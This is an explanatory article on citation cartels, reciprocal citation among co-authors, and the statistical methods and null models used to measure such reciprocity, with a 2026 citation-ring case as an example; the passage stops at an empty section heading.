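# Reciprocal citation among co-authors, citation cartels, and citation counts as signals for AI research

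## Citations, co-authors and citation cartels

A citation is a reference in one scholarly paper to another. Universities, funders and ranking services use the number of citations that a paper, researcher or journal receives as a rough measure of influence or quality. Many citations come from people close to the author. Researchers who have written papers together tend to cite each other afterwards, and to return each other's citations, far more often than strangers do. In-group citation means citation by someone in the same circle of co-authors or the same organisation, whatever the motive. Much of it probably has innocent causes, since people who write together usually work on the same problems, but some of it does not. A citation cartel is a group whose members cite each other more than the relevance of their work justifies, in order to raise their citation counts.

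If in-group citation is common, it is unclear what a citation count measures. This used to matter mainly to appointment committees and grant panels. It now also matters in AI, because some researchers use citation counts to train models that judge research, or to grade the research that models produce. By habitually citing each other, co-authors could raise their counts and so influence what a model learns to treat as good work.

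### The citation ring of 2026

In May 2026 Retraction Watch (2026), a news site that follows retractions and research misconduct, reported on a network of co-authors around Thippa Reddy Gadekallu, a computer scientist at Zhejiang A&F University in China. The report centered on the h-index, a measure J. E. Hirsch proposed in 2005. An author's h-index is the largest number h such that the author has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4. Reaching 5 would take three more citations, one for the fourth paper and two for the fifth. Each further increase requires more papers with more citations each, so an h-index normally grows more slowly as it rises.

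David Robert Grimes, who examined the citation records for Retraction Watch, found that Gadekallu's h-index rose from 10 to 69 in three consecutive yearly jumps of 17, 23 and 19. The largest one-year increase for John Ioannidis, an extraordinarily prolific researcher, was 16. The h-indexes of Gadekallu's closest collaborators also rose steeply. Gautam Srivastava of Brandon University in Canada, who published 68 papers with Gadekallu between 2019 and 2024, went from an h-index of 9 in 2018 to 74.

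Members of the network allegedly used peer review to collect citations. The evidence comes largely from the economist Maria de los Ángeles Oviedo-García, who used review reports that a few publishers make public. *The Extortionists* (Oviedo-García, 2025) examines 31 articles that Gadekallu had handled as an editor, 29 of them for the journal PLOS One. Reviewers had told the authors to cite 79 papers. Gadekallu was an author of 35 of these, and his frequent co-authors had written most of the others. Oviedo-García includes the 35 in the 79, while Retraction Watch gives them as two separate counts. The article is openly hostile, but anyone can check the reports it relies on.

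Hung-Wen Chiu, a biomedical engineer in Taiwan, submitted a paper on classifying medical images to PLOS One in April 2021. Gadekallu, as editor, sent it to two reviewers. Apart from asking Chiu to cite two of Gadekallu's articles and two by a collaborator, both reviewers made only brief, generic comments. Chiu thought none of the four articles was particularly relevant but cited one, and PLOS One accepted the paper five days after Chiu submitted the revision. In *Gaming the peer review system*, Oviedo-García, Aquarius and Bishop describe a similar network in gynaecological oncology, which they call a "review mill", a group of people who write generic reviews that typically ask for citations to their own work.

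Gadekallu told Retraction Watch that he typically relied on collaborators for peer reviews, but he denied "any behind the scenes coordination, pressure, or exchange regarding citations". Srivastava also denied taking part in a citation ring, and said his many collaborators might partly explain his numbers. The journal Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience retracted 122 articles from a special issue that listed both men as guest editors, citing "inappropriate citations" and "peer-review manipulation" among other grounds. Gadekallu replied that his role was nominal and that he had edited none of the articles. He has four retractions of his own, which he calls isolated anomalies. PLOS One dismissed him from its editorial board in October 2024, and its publisher's investigation was still open in May 2026. Retraction Watch had added no outcome to its report by late November.

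The public record contains the requests, the retractions and a very unusual growth curve, but no agreement to trade citations. It also doesn't name the reviewer behind most of the requests. As Grimes said, "There is no test which is a smoking gun for metric manipulation."

In an unsigned comment below the article, someone writing in the first person as if they were Gadekallu asks how many citations anyone could realistically get by asking. The 31 edited articles contain slightly more than one request per article for Gadekallu's own work. If he had asked at that rate in all 949 papers that the database Web of Science lists him as reviewing, and every author had complied, he would have gained about 1,100 citations. His papers had more than 23,000 by 2025, according to Fisch (2026), in *Uncovering a "citation ring"*. Requests by collaborators at other journals would add to the 1,100, but outsiders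 cannot count them. Still, requests of the documented kind seem to account for only a small part of the total. The rest must come from some mixture of real interest in fashionable subjects, ordinary citation among more than 1,000 co-authors, and other causes, but nobody has published the proportions.

### What a citation is taken to show, and why people trade in it

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, says citations are "perceived to be a barometer of productivity and quality". An author who cites a paper has presumably read it and found it useful, and many citations from independent readers are hard to get without doing something worthwhile. In *Toward the Discovery of Citation Cartels in Citation Networks*, Fister, Fister and Perc (2016) recall an ideal on which the only right citations are those from unknown readers, who come across the work before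 they know its author.

Using citation counts as a signal assumes that the citing author is independent and that one citation means about as much as another. The second assumption fails even when everyone is honest. Gupta, Udandarao and Bandi (2026), in *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs*, point out that a citation may reflect direct use of a method, a comparison of results, broad background or mere ceremony, but a count weights them all equally.

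Citation counts nonetheless save a great deal of time. A committee with two hundred applicants cannot read all their work, but it can sort them by h-index. The usual measure for journals is the impact factor, roughly the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive in a year. Iztok Fister Jr. told Retraction Watch in an interview that such indicators had become part of the criteria for funding and for habilitation, the qualification for a professorship in parts of Europe, and that researchers and universities were under growing pressure to do well on them.

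Adding a citation takes an author almost no effort, but it permanently adds to a count that committees credit to the person cited. Two people can therefore both benefit by citing each other. Peer reviewers can also pressure authors into adding citations. An opinion piece in The Analytical Scientist describes the choice facing a junior researcher whose reviewer wants extra citations: refuse and risk rejection, or agree, which gives the reviewer a higher h-index and the researcher a publication.

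Some of the trade appears to be commercial. Xu Yue (2026) reported in the newspaper *China Science Daily* on an analysis of 33,159 papers in 20 high-impact cancer journals by the statistician Adrian Barnett and colleagues. They used a language model to flag papers that resembled the output of paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts. The 4,085 flagged papers were cited up to twice as often as the rest and tended to cite other suspicious papers. Barnett thinks dishonest buyers get high citations as part of the deal. He concedes that the model mistakes some genuine papers for fakes but argues that the sample is large enough for the overall trend to hold.

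Getting caught may not do much harm to an author's career either. McIntosh (2026), in *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, traced 278 authors from a network that sold authorship and was exposed in August 2022. Over 90% kept publishing, and 23% had links to a grant. McIntosh wants funders to examine who has written with whom, alongside citation counts.

### Self-citation, co-author citation and distant citation

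To say anything precise about citation among friends, one needs a way of sorting citations by the relationship between the authors. Martin, Ball and colleagues (2013), in *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing*, use three classes, which they take from earlier work by Wallace and colleagues:

- A **self-citation** links two papers that share at least one author.
- A **co-author citation** links two papers with no shared author, where an author of one has earlier written with an author of the other.
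- A **distant citation** is any other citation.

Suppose that Ana and Ben publish paper 1 in 2018, and that none of the people below has published anything else.

| Citing paper | Cited paper | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 2 (2020), by Ana and Chen | Paper 1, by Ana and Ben | Self-citation | Ana is an author of both |
| Paper 3 (2021), by Ben and Dara | Paper 2, by Ana and Chen | Co-author citation | No shared author, but Ben wrote paper 1 with Ana |
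| Paper 4 (2022), by Emil | Paper 2, by Ana and Chen | Distant citation | Emil has written with neither |

Later collaborations don't change a citation's class. If Emil and Ana write a paper together in 2023, Emil's 2022 citation is still distant. The classes also apply to pairs of papers, not pairs of people. In the first row, the citation Ben gains from paper 2 counts as a self-citation because of Ana, even though Ben had no part in writing paper 2.

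Martin and colleagues applied the scheme to more than 460,000 papers published from 1893 to 2009 in the Physical Review, a family of physics journals. About 20% of the citations were self-citations and 75 to 80% were distant, which leaves a small share for co-authors. The true co-author share must be higher, because the data omit collaborations that produced papers only in other journals.

"Distant" refers only to publication records. Two colleagues who share an office but have never published together are distant in this sense, which is why in-group citation, which also takes a common organisation into account, is the wider notion. The citation that Chiu added at the reviewers' request is also distant, assuming he had never written with any of the authors concerned. In the data it looks like independent recognition from a stranger in Taiwan, and a committee that excluded every self-citation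 and co-author citation would still count it.

### Two definitions of a citation cartel

Fister and colleagues define a citation cartel by analogy with a community in network science, which is a set of people with significantly more links among themselves than to outsiders. A cartel is a group of authors who cite each other disproportionately more than they cite other groups working on the same subject. In principle, one could determine from a citation database alone whether a group meets this definition, since it doesn't depend on intent.

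The common definition requires intent. The Wikipedia article *Citation cartel* describes authors who "collude" to increase their citation impact artificially, and COPE similarly describes manipulation as behaviour "intended to inflate citation counts for personal gain". COPE's 2019 categories, which the University of Hong Kong's library reproduces in *Unmasking and Combating Publishing Malpractices 2*, are stricter still, since each covers excessive citation "solely to increase" someone's count. Read literally, they don't cover a citation made partly as a favour and partly because it is relevant, as many favours probably are.

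Fister and colleagues are not very careful about whether motive is part of what makes a group a cartel. In their introduction, they write that cartel members cite each other "in order to" raise their numbers, but their formal definition does not include motive.

A group can meet either definition without meeting the other. Imagine twelve people who study one rare mineral within a field of three hundred geologists. They cite each other constantly because nobody else has written about the mineral, and none of them intends to inflate citation counts. If "the same subject" means geology, they cite each other disproportionately and count as a cartel under the pattern definition. If it means the mineral, there is no other group to compare them with, so the definition can't be applied. The phrase is meant to protect honest specialists, but how well it does so depends on how narrowly the analyst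 draws the subject. Gupta and colleagues assume that dense internal citation is not suspicious in itself, because legitimate research communities are dense too. Even when the pattern is extreme, as with the tiny closed loops of co-authors in *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (2026), we can't tell from the numbers what the members agreed.

People can also inflate citation counts on purpose without citing each other. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026) identified 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists, which repeatedly boosted the same few authors. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for different authors to repeatedly cite exactly the same set of papers. But the citations run only from these papers to the authors they boost, so a search for mutual citation would miss them. The requests to Chiu follow the same one-way pattern, since nothing in the record suggests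 that Gadekallu's circle cited Chiu in return.

Journals also engage in citation stacking, which is the exchange of citations between journals at an abnormally high rate. Some authors use the term more broadly, for any excessive citation of someone else's work. Clarivate, which publishes impact factors, withholds them from journals it catches exchanging citations in this way, and Retraction Watch (2025) reported four such cases that year. Clarivate bases its decision on the citation pattern alone. "We do not presume a motive", a spokesperson told Retraction Watch (2024) after an earlier round of suppressions.

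Clarivate can say that because it is only withdrawing a number. Calling a researcher a member of a cartel is an accusation, and Fister and colleagues warn that making it based on a pattern is "very dangerous". In the interview, Fister Jr. called an exact definition "quite impossible" and described his algorithm's output as a list of candidates whose papers experts would then have to read. He also thought that only a tiny fraction of researchers took part in such cartels.

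Even if that last estimate is right, it is less reassuring about citation counts than about researchers. Ten citations that two friends exchange in good faith raise their totals as much as ten exchanged by arrangement. The good-faith citations carry some information, since the citing author thought the work relevant, but they come from someone who already knew the work and its author, which a bare count doesn't show.

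## How reciprocal citation between two authors is measured

Sorting citations into self-citations, co-author citations and distant citations shows how close the authors are, but not whether the person cited ever cites back. A citation is reciprocated when there is also one in the opposite direction. Two papers almost never cite each other, because the older one was finished before the newer one existed. Measuring reciprocity therefore requires assigning citations to authors and adding them up over many papers, and there are several ways to do that.

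In *Reciprocity and success in academic careers*, Li, Aste and colleagues (2018) developed a measure that also accounts for how much reciprocity to expect by chance. They applied it to the same Physical Review journals Martin and colleagues used. The paper's final version was published in 2019 as *Reciprocity and impact in academic careers*.

### Matching citations one for one

Li and colleagues use a network of authors in which the link from author i to author j has a weight, c_ij, equal to the number of times i has cited j. The number of reciprocated citations between the two is the smaller of the two weights, min(c_ij, c_ji). If i has cited j twice and j has cited i seven times, two citations in each direction are reciprocated, and five of j's are not.

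Squartini, Picciolo and colleagues (2012), in *Reciprocity of weighted networks*, had proposed the same rule for networks of any kind. They explain why it is better than subtracting one weight from the other. Weights of 0 and 10 have the same difference as weights of 10,000 and 10,010, although the first exchange goes only one way and the second is almost even.

Suppose A receives 4 citations from B and 6 from C, and cites B 6 times and C once. All three write alone, and B and C exchange citations with nobody else.

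| | Citations to A | Citations from A | A's reciprocated citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 5 |

A matched 5 of the 10 citations received, a raw share of 0.5. B matched 4 of 6, a share of two thirds. C received only one citation and matched it, so C's share is 1, the highest possible. But C gave six citations in total and did worst out of the exchange. A high share means that an author's citations come from people the author also cites, not that the author benefited from the exchange.

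The rule does not account for timing or relevance. A citation returned after thirty years counts as much as one returned the next month.

### Subtracting what chance would produce

In a small field where everyone cites everyone, many citations will find a match without anybody returning a favour. Raw shares therefore tend to be high in dense networks and low in sparse ones. To allow for this, Li and colleagues use a null model, a randomised version of the citation network that keeps chosen features fixed and shows what to expect without the behaviour under study. They generate many such networks, work out the author's share in each, and take the average as the expected share. The author's excess reciprocity is then:

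excess reciprocity = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

If four randomised networks give A matches for 3, 4, 5 and 3 citations out of 10, the expected share is 0.375, and A's excess reciprocity is (0.5 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.2. A has 1.25 more matches than expected by chance, which is a fifth of the 6.25 citations expected to go unmatched. An excess of 0 means that the author reciprocates as much as the null model predicts, and a negative value means less.

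Garlaschelli and Loffredo introduced the formula in 2004, and Squartini and colleagues extended it to weighted networks. It takes the surplus of reciprocated citations over the share expected by chance and divides it by the largest surplus possible, so the same score can correspond to very different numbers of reciprocated citations. Li and colleagues give the example of an author with 100 citations and a score of 0.1. If the expected share is one half, the author has reciprocated 55 of them, but if it is one fifth, only 28.

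The score is unstable for anyone with few citations. If A had matched one more citation, the excess would have jumped from 0.2 to 0.36. Li and colleagues mostly report averages over large groups of authors, where such jumps even out.

Another difficulty is that highly cited authors cannot match all the citations they receive. Someone who receives 1,000 citations and makes 100 has a raw share of at most 0.1. If the expected share is 0.05, the excess cannot rise above about 0.05, because the formula divides by the distance from the expected share to 1, and this author cannot reach a share of 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such authors lack the outgoing citations, and point out that the null model preserves each author's level of success. This correctly lowers the expected share but does not remove the limit. The limit could explain part of any gap in excess reciprocity between famous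 and obscure scientists.

### The citation-swapping null model

The randomisation works on papers, since that is where people actually make citations. Take four papers, W, X, Y and Z, where W cites X and Y cites Z. One step goes as follows:

1. Pick two citations at random, here W's citation of X and Y's citation of Z.
2. Propose a swap, so that W would cite Z and Y would cite X.
3. Check the dates. In each new citation, the citing paper must be newer than the cited one.
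4. Check closeness. In each new citation, either the two papers share an author, or an author of one has cited an author of the other at least once in the real data.
5. If the swap passes both checks, carry it out with probability one half.

Li and colleagues repeat this until the network reaches a statistical equilibrium, and then collect independent samples.

If W (2005) cites X (2001) and Y (2006) cites Z (2003), a swap that makes W cite Z and Y cite X passes the date check, because both papers still cite older ones. Swaps change where citations come from, but not how many references a paper makes or how many citations it receives, so every author keeps the same citation count and h-index. If X's author had cited W's author in some other paper, the swap removes the reciprocated citation between them.

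The 2018 preprint states the date check backwards, requiring W to be older than Z and Y to be older than X. No swap could meet that requirement. W cites X and Y cites Z, so X is older than W and Z is older than Y. If W were also older than Z, and Y older than X, then X would be older than itself. With no swaps, the randomised networks would be identical to the real one and everybody's excess reciprocity would be zero. Li and colleagues report values well above zero, and they write in the same appendix that newer papers cite older ones, so the mistake is almost certainly in the wording, not the computation.

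The date check is important because papers can only cite earlier work. *Transitive Reduction of Citation Networks* (2013) describes a test that rewires every citation in a network while keeping the order of the papers and their citation counts fixed. Much of the network's structure survived because of this constraint on dates. Without a date check, a null model could include a physicist of the 1930s citing one of the 1990s, and real authors would be compared with exchanges that could never have happened.

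Simpler ways of swapping citations suit other questions. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), which studies papers that go unnoticed for years before attracting attention, also randomises the Physical Review network, with 50 swaps per citation. That procedure keeps each paper's citation totals but scrambles the timing of its citations, because the paper set out to explain that timing.

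### Other ways to count a returned citation

Martin and colleagues measured reciprocity in the same journals by checking, for each citation from one author to another, whether the cited author returned it in at least one later publication. They excluded self-citations and did not match citations one for one. They calculated the share of citations returned "when possible", which presumably excludes cited authors who had no later chance to reciprocate, and did so separately for co-authors and for everyone else.

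This measure depends on the order of citations but apparently not on their number. If C cited A six times and A then cited C once, that citation would seem to reciprocate all six. If A had cited C before C's six citations, it would reciprocate none of them.

*Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* counts people instead of citations. Its reciprocity rate is the share of the people an author cites who also cite that author, however often. The three methods give very different results for the same author A:

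| Method | What it counts | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| One-for-one matching | Citations A received and has matched | 5 of 10 |
| Later returns | Citations A received and later returned at least once | Anything from 0 to 10 of 10, depending on the dates |
| Partners | People A cites who also cite A | 2 of 2 |

Because reciprocal citation can be measured in different ways, 50% in one paper and 100% in another could describe the same behaviour. Counting later returns comes closest to the everyday idea of returning a favour, because the favour has to come first. Matching citations one for one gives a better idea of how much of a citation count depends on exchange.

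Martin and colleagues also had no null model that accounted for shared subjects. They compared their shares only with what uniformly random citation would produce. They acknowledged that people who cite each other probably work on the same subject, and said they knew of no model detailed enough to predict how much reciprocity that alone would create. Li and colleagues tried to fill this gap.

### How team size inflates the counts

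So far A, B and C have written alone, which few scientists do. Li and colleagues treat every author of a citing paper as having cited every author of the cited paper, so when a five-author paper cites a four-author paper, it counts as 20 author-to-author citations. In their data, about 4.1 million citations between papers became 40.4 million between authors, an average of nearly ten for each citation between papers. They had already dropped all papers with more than ten authors, about a tenth of the total. Otherwise, a single citation between two papers with 500 authors each would have counted 250,000 times.

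Large teams can therefore dominate the totals. If the team of four later cites the team of five, citations become reciprocal for all 20 pairs of authors, so two references produce 40 reciprocated citations. Two solo authors who cite each other once produce only two reciprocated citations.

The usual remedy is to divide by team size. Radicchi, Fortunato and colleagues (2009), in *Diffusion of scientific credits and the ranking of scientists*, give each author-to-author citation a weight of 1/(number of citing authors × number of cited authors). The 20 citations in the example then weigh 1/20 each and add up to one, so each reference counts once regardless of team size. *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* uses the same weights, but its reciprocity rate depends only on the number of partners.

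Weighting can greatly change an author's result. For example, a physicist who writes alone might receive two citations, one from a ten-author paper and one from a single-author paper. Without weights, these count as 11 citations, one from each citing author. The raw share is then 10 out of 11 if the physicist cites back only the team, and 1 out of 11 if the physicist cites back only the single author. With weights, each paper counts as one citation, so the share is one half in both cases.

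However, weighting can make an equal exchange look unequal under one-for-one matching. Suppose D and E have each written a paper alone. D cites E's paper in another solo paper, which gives a weight of 1. E cites D's paper in an article written with four co-authors, which gives a weight of 1/5. The smaller weight is 1/5, so four fifths of the citation E received counts as unreturned, even though each has cited the other once.

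The null model accounts for some of the inflation, because Li and colleagues turn papers into pairs of authors the same way in the randomised and real networks. But swaps preserve citation counts only when citations are counted by paper. If W has five authors and Y has one, X's author goes from five author-to-author citations to one when Y takes W's place. To check the effect of team size, Li, Aste and colleagues repeated the analysis on papers with at most three authors, where one reference can produce no more than nine author-to-author citations (*Supplementary Information for Reciprocity and success in academic careers*). Their main finding, that more successful physicists show less excess reciprocity, still held.

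### Names, missing journals and joint papers

All these methods require knowing which papers each person wrote, and the Physical Review does not give its authors unique identifiers. Martin and colleagues merged names that probably belonged to the same author, which reduced 328,938 distinct names to 235,533 people. They checked 190 pairs of similar names by hand and found that the procedure had wrongly merged two people in 3% of cases and wrongly split one person in 12%.

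These errors distort reciprocity in opposite directions. If the data split one physicist into two, B may cite one half and be cited by the other, which hides a real exchange. If the data merge two people called J. Li, B may cite one and be cited by the other, which creates a false exchange. Radicchi and colleagues found that "Li, J" and "Yu, Z" ranked very high on plain citation counts because each name stood for many people. Li and colleagues, who used a different set of merged names, checked whether common Asian, Spanish or Latin American surnames had affected their results by repeating the analysis on authors based in the United States, and found the same overall patterns.

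Data from one publisher also leave out most of the literature. Of the 9.4 million references that Radicchi and colleagues found in Physical Review papers up to 2006, only 3.9 million, or 41%, pointed to other Physical Review papers. The data included no references from other journals. As a rough illustration, suppose two physicists cite each other once and each citation has an independent 41% chance of being in the data. A citation in the data would then have a visible match only 41% of the time, although the true share is 100%. Since the null model uses the same incomplete data, the expected share falls too, but not necessarily by as much.

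Joint papers can also create reciprocity. If A and B write a paper together and each later cites it in a paper of their own, then counted by author, A has cited B and B has cited A, although both may simply have been referring to their own earlier work. Both citations are self-citations, which Martin and colleagues excluded when they calculated reciprocity between co-authors. Li and colleagues included self-citations in their main analysis, but when they repeated the career analysis without them, successful physicists again showed less excess reciprocity. That check does not measure how much of the total reciprocity in physics comes from joint papers.

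### How much depends on the null model

Squartini and colleagues calculated excess reciprocity for 70 biological, social and economic networks, using three null models for each. For five networks of banks, the excess was slightly positive, between 0.02 and 0.07, when the null model preserved each bank's incoming and outgoing totals on average. When the null model assumed that the two totals balanced, the excess fell to between −0.26 and −0.40. The same banks thus seemed to reciprocate slightly more than chance under the first model and much less than chance under the second. The sign does not always depend on the null model, since social networks were clearly positive under all three.

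For citations, the most consequential choice is probably whom the null model allows an author to cite. Without the closeness check, a paper on superconductors could end up citing one on galaxies. Such swaps should produce few matches, which would make the expected share low and the excess high. Yet Li and colleagues write that dropping the check gives "much lower" levels of excess reciprocity. Since the observed share is the same in both cases, this could be true only if swaps across all of physics produced more matches than swaps among people who already cite each other. That would be very strange, so Li and colleagues probably stated the comparison backwards.

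The closeness check can also hide reciprocal citation, because Li and colleagues judge closeness by who has cited whom. If a ring of ten authors cited only each other, all about equally often, every permitted swap would keep the citations inside the ring. The randomised networks would then contain nearly as much reciprocity as the real one, so the measured excess would be close to zero even if the arrangement were blatant.

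Li and colleagues also tried null models that allow swaps only within scientific communities. One method divided the authors into 47 communities and another into 2,458, and successful physicists showed less excess reciprocity with both. But these communities come from citation patterns too, and a group that cites itself heavily for any reason is likely to count as its own community.

Comparing the content of papers would avoid this circularity. *Citation proximus*, a study of what predicts citations, found that similar content was the second most important predictor, after a shared author. A null model could allow swaps only between papers with similar content, so that a paper on one kind of superconductor could trade references only with papers on nearly the same topic. The model would then compare two authors who cite each other with other pairs who had about as much reason to cite each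 other.

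## Why co-authors cite each other back

Physicists return citations from past co-authors about three times as often as citations from other people. Martin and colleagues found that, excluding self-citations, cited authors in the Physical Review papers later returned 43.8% of citations from past co-authors and 13.5% of citations from people they had never written with.

People who have written together usually work on the same subject, so each has good reason to cite the other. They may also return favours, citing someone partly because that person cited them. Martin and colleagues could not separate these two explanations, because people who cite each other probably work on similar things, and past co-authors' work is probably even more similar.

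Shared subjects could produce the whole difference, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that people working on the same narrow topic return half of each other's citations, that everyone else returns 5%, and that co-authorship itself has no effect. If 86% of citations between co-authors stay within a narrow topic, but only 19% of citations between other people do, the return rates are about 44% and 14%, almost exactly what Martin and colleagues observed. To find out whether favours play a part, one has to compare co-authors with other people whose work is equally close.

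### Comparing people with similar interests

Li and colleagues tried to make this comparison using physicists' reference lists. For each pair of authors, they divided the number of papers that both had cited during their careers by the number that at least one of them had cited. If two physicists have each cited 100 papers, with 20 in common, the overlap is 20/180, or about 0.11. Pairs with more overlap cited each other more, as expected if shared subjects matter. But at every level of overlap, co-authors on average cited each other more than people who had never written together.

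This suggests that shared subjects do not fully explain why co-authors cite each other back, but the comparison is rough. Two co-authors may have worked on the same narrow problem in the same years, while another pair with the same overlap may share only the standard references of a large field. When both co-authors later cite a joint paper, each also appears to cite the other, and Li and colleagues do not mention removing these cases from this comparison. On the other hand, co-authors share the entire reference list of every joint paper, so their separate work may look more similar than it is.

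Li and colleagues also measure exchange differently from Martin and colleagues. They describe their measure as the reciprocated citations between two authors divided by all the citations the two received. Suppose two co-authors cite each other ten times each, two other people cite each other once each, and each of the four receives 100 citations. Both pairs have returned every citation, but the co-authors score ten times higher. The result therefore shows that co-authors exchange more citations than others with similar references, but not that they are more likely to return any given citation.

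*Geography, Ties, and Knowledge Flows* (Head, Li and Minondo, 2019) provides a stricter test by comparing mathematics papers that cited a given article with papers from the same year and field that did not. The odds of a citation were nearly five times as high when the citing and cited authors had written together. The probability was still small, because most possible citations never happen.

Head and colleagues also looked at 13 other ties, such as having had the same doctoral adviser or having worked at the same university. On average, one tie raised the odds by 80%. The figure fell to 46% when they compared only papers on more narrowly defined subjects and accounted for whether other papers had cited the two together. Shared subject matter explains a good part of the apparent effect of personal ties, and a finer comparison might show that it explains more.

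*Social determinants of citations* (D'Ippoliti, Gobbi and colleagues, 2023) studied all pairs among 2,764 economists in the United Kingdom from 1980 to 2019. After accounting for how many references the two had in common, it reports that economists who had written together the year before cited each other 3 to 4.5 times as often as other pairs did. The coefficients in its table imply a wider range, from about two to five times. Some of these citations may be self-citations, since an economist who cites their own joint paper also cites its other author.

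An older study, *Normative versus social constructivist processes in the allocation of citations* (Baldi, 1998), found no such effect in papers on celestial masers, which are natural sources of intense microwaves in space. A paper's content and quality helped predict who cited it, but social ties between authors did not. The subject is so specialised that most researchers in it could probably keep up with all the relevant papers, whoever wrote them.

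Comparable research on computer science alone is hard to find. The physics percentages may not apply to computer science, because the data end in 2010 and come from journals, whereas computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences.

### Knowing the work

A third explanation is that authors can only cite papers they know about, and they are more likely to know about a former co-author's work than about an equally relevant paper by a stranger. Two people who follow each other's work will therefore cite each other more than they cite others in their field, even if neither is returning a favour.

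Head and colleagues favour this explanation, and their best evidence comes from a large annual conference, the Joint Mathematics Meetings. When two mathematicians attended the same meeting, one was hardly any more likely to cite the other, but if one presented a paper there, the odds that the other would cite it were about eight times higher. Having a chance to hear about the work seems to have mattered much more than meeting the person.

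The direction of citations between teachers and students also fits the spread of knowledge better than an exchange of favours. Knowledge tends to pass from teacher to student, whereas exchanging favours should produce citations in both directions. Mathematicians cited their doctoral advisers at about four times the normal odds, and advisers cited their former students at about three times. Mathematicians also cited their adviser's adviser at nearly three times the normal odds, but there was no clear sign of extra citations in return. However, junior researchers may also cite senior ones out of deference or in the hope of help later, which would produce much the same pattern.

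Head and colleagues also found that ties mattered more for recent papers, papers with few citations and papers from a different field. They argue that people are least likely to hear about these papers otherwise, and that loyalty within a clique would not explain the pattern. This is less convincing for papers with few citations, because a friend's favour also makes the most difference to a paper that hardly anybody else cites.

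The average effect of a personal tie on the odds of citation rose from 72% in 1990 to 94% in 2007. This is surprising if ties work mainly by spreading information, since one might expect search engines and online archives to have made them less important. Head and colleagues suggest that cheaper calls and flights helped mathematicians stay in touch, but they did not test this.

The speed of citation doesn't show why co-authors cite each other either. Martin and colleagues found that physicists cited their co-authors' papers an average of 6.9 years after publication, compared with 9.0 years for papers by more distant authors. Zingg, Nanumyan and Schweitzer (2019), in *Citations Driven by Social Connections?*, studied nine physics journals and found that the citation rate of papers by authors with more past co-authors peaked sooner and then declined faster. Co-authors probably hear about new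 work early, but people doing each other favours could cite it just as quickly.

Even co-authors are far from certain to cite each other. In *A network-based citation indicator of scientific performance*, Schulz, Uzzi and colleagues (2018) studied 120,000 authors from many fields who had each received at least 1,000 citations between 2000 and 2009. A new paper by a former co-author had about a 10% chance of citing one of these authors, while an author's own new paper had about a 90% chance of citing their earlier work.

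Researchers can also look for citations given as favours by studying acknowledgements, where authors thank people for comments or other help. *Citations and gender diversity in reciprocal acknowledgement networks* (2021) examined researchers who thank each other in their papers. On average, they cited more than twice as many papers by others in such exchanges as outside researchers did. But only 0.4% to 13% of the citations within these groups were between two people who had thanked each other. If researchers gave citations in return for help, one would expect more of them to go to the helper. The pattern looks more like that of a community whose members read and comment on each other's work.

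### The case against suspecting close collaborators

Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2011), in *A small world of citations?*, argue more broadly that heavy citation among collaborators need not be nepotism. They analysed more than 2.6 million papers in eight fields, including astronomy, biochemistry, economics and history. For each reference to a paper from the previous ten years, they checked whether any cited author had recently written with a citing author.

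Astronomers often cite recent co-authors, which may be partly because they have so many. When Wallace and colleagues looked only at papers with five or fewer authors, the share of citations to co-authors fell, while the share of self-citations stayed the same.

They then compared the number of citations to recent co-authors with the number expected if references were chosen at random within the field. From 1986 to 1995, the ratio was about 65 in astronomy, 155 in biochemistry, 74 in economics and 20 in history. Oddly, given these figures, they write in their abstract that there is "little tendency" to cite people nearby in the network of co-authors. But the comparison does not account for topic, so a high ratio is not evidence of favouritism. Biochemistry contains many groups working on largely separate problems. A reference chosen at random from the whole field would usually be irrelevant,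 so citing the few people who work on the same problem produces a very high ratio.

Papers with unusually many self-citations were hardly more likely than others to cite co-authors unusually often. If authors did both to raise citation counts, we would expect the two habits to occur together more often. Authors who cited co-authors heavily also tended to cite their co-authors' co-authors, as we would expect of people who follow the work of a whole research community.

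Wallace and colleagues conclude that large groups that use each other's work are not necessarily "citation cartels". They did not check whether the people cited ever cited back, so their results are weak evidence about favours between particular people. They do warn that independent reviewers for papers and grants can be hard to find in closely connected fields.

### Why the gap to the null model widened

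In physics, Li and colleagues count about 8.5 million of 40.4 million author-to-author citations as reciprocated, or 21%. If researchers trade citations to improve their metrics, reciprocity should have grown as metrics became more important. Excess reciprocity, which adjusts for the amount a null model predicts, rose fairly steadily from 1950 until the early 1990s, but then stayed near 0.15.

The rise in reciprocity overlaps with the early growth of citation indexes, the first of which appeared in 1964. But reciprocity stopped rising just as universities and funders were using citation counts more. Li and colleagues speculate that the internet gave physicists more papers to choose from and so diluted the exchange of citations. They also say their results cannot provide direct evidence of deliberate manipulation.

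Co-authors' share of reciprocated citations grew from about 40% in the 1950s to about 50% in the 1990s, while it shrank in the null model. Li and colleagues interpret the widening gap as "an echo of the academic community's collective incentive" to raise individual metrics. A simpler explanation for at least some of the growth is that physicists had more co-authors to exchange citations with. Over the century that Martin and colleagues studied, the average number of co-authors a physicist had in a five-year period rose from just over one to more than ten, even excluding the largest collaborations. They found that this increase could account for the modest rise in the share of citations going to co-authors.

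The gap between the actual self-citation rate and the null model's rate can widen without any change in behaviour. Physicists' self-citations stayed near 20% of the total for decades, while the share in the null model fell sharply. The model reassigns citations among papers by people close to the citing authors, and an author's own work makes up a smaller share of those papers as the literature grows.

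Suppose a physicist in 1955 could cite 50 papers, five of them the physicist's own. Random choice would produce 10% self-citations. If a physicist in 1995 also had five papers but could cite 500, random choice would produce 1%. If both cite themselves 20% of the time, the excess over random choice grows from 10 to 19 percentage points, although the later physicist is no more self-promoting. Scientists cite themselves more often than random choice would predict because they build on their own earlier results, which do not become less relevant when other people publish more.

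Wallace and colleagues also found that self-citation rates were stable, at around 20% in the natural sciences and 10% in the social sciences (their abstract swaps the two figures). This stability fits a lasting habit of building on one's own work better than a response to the rise of metrics.

### Reciprocity and career success

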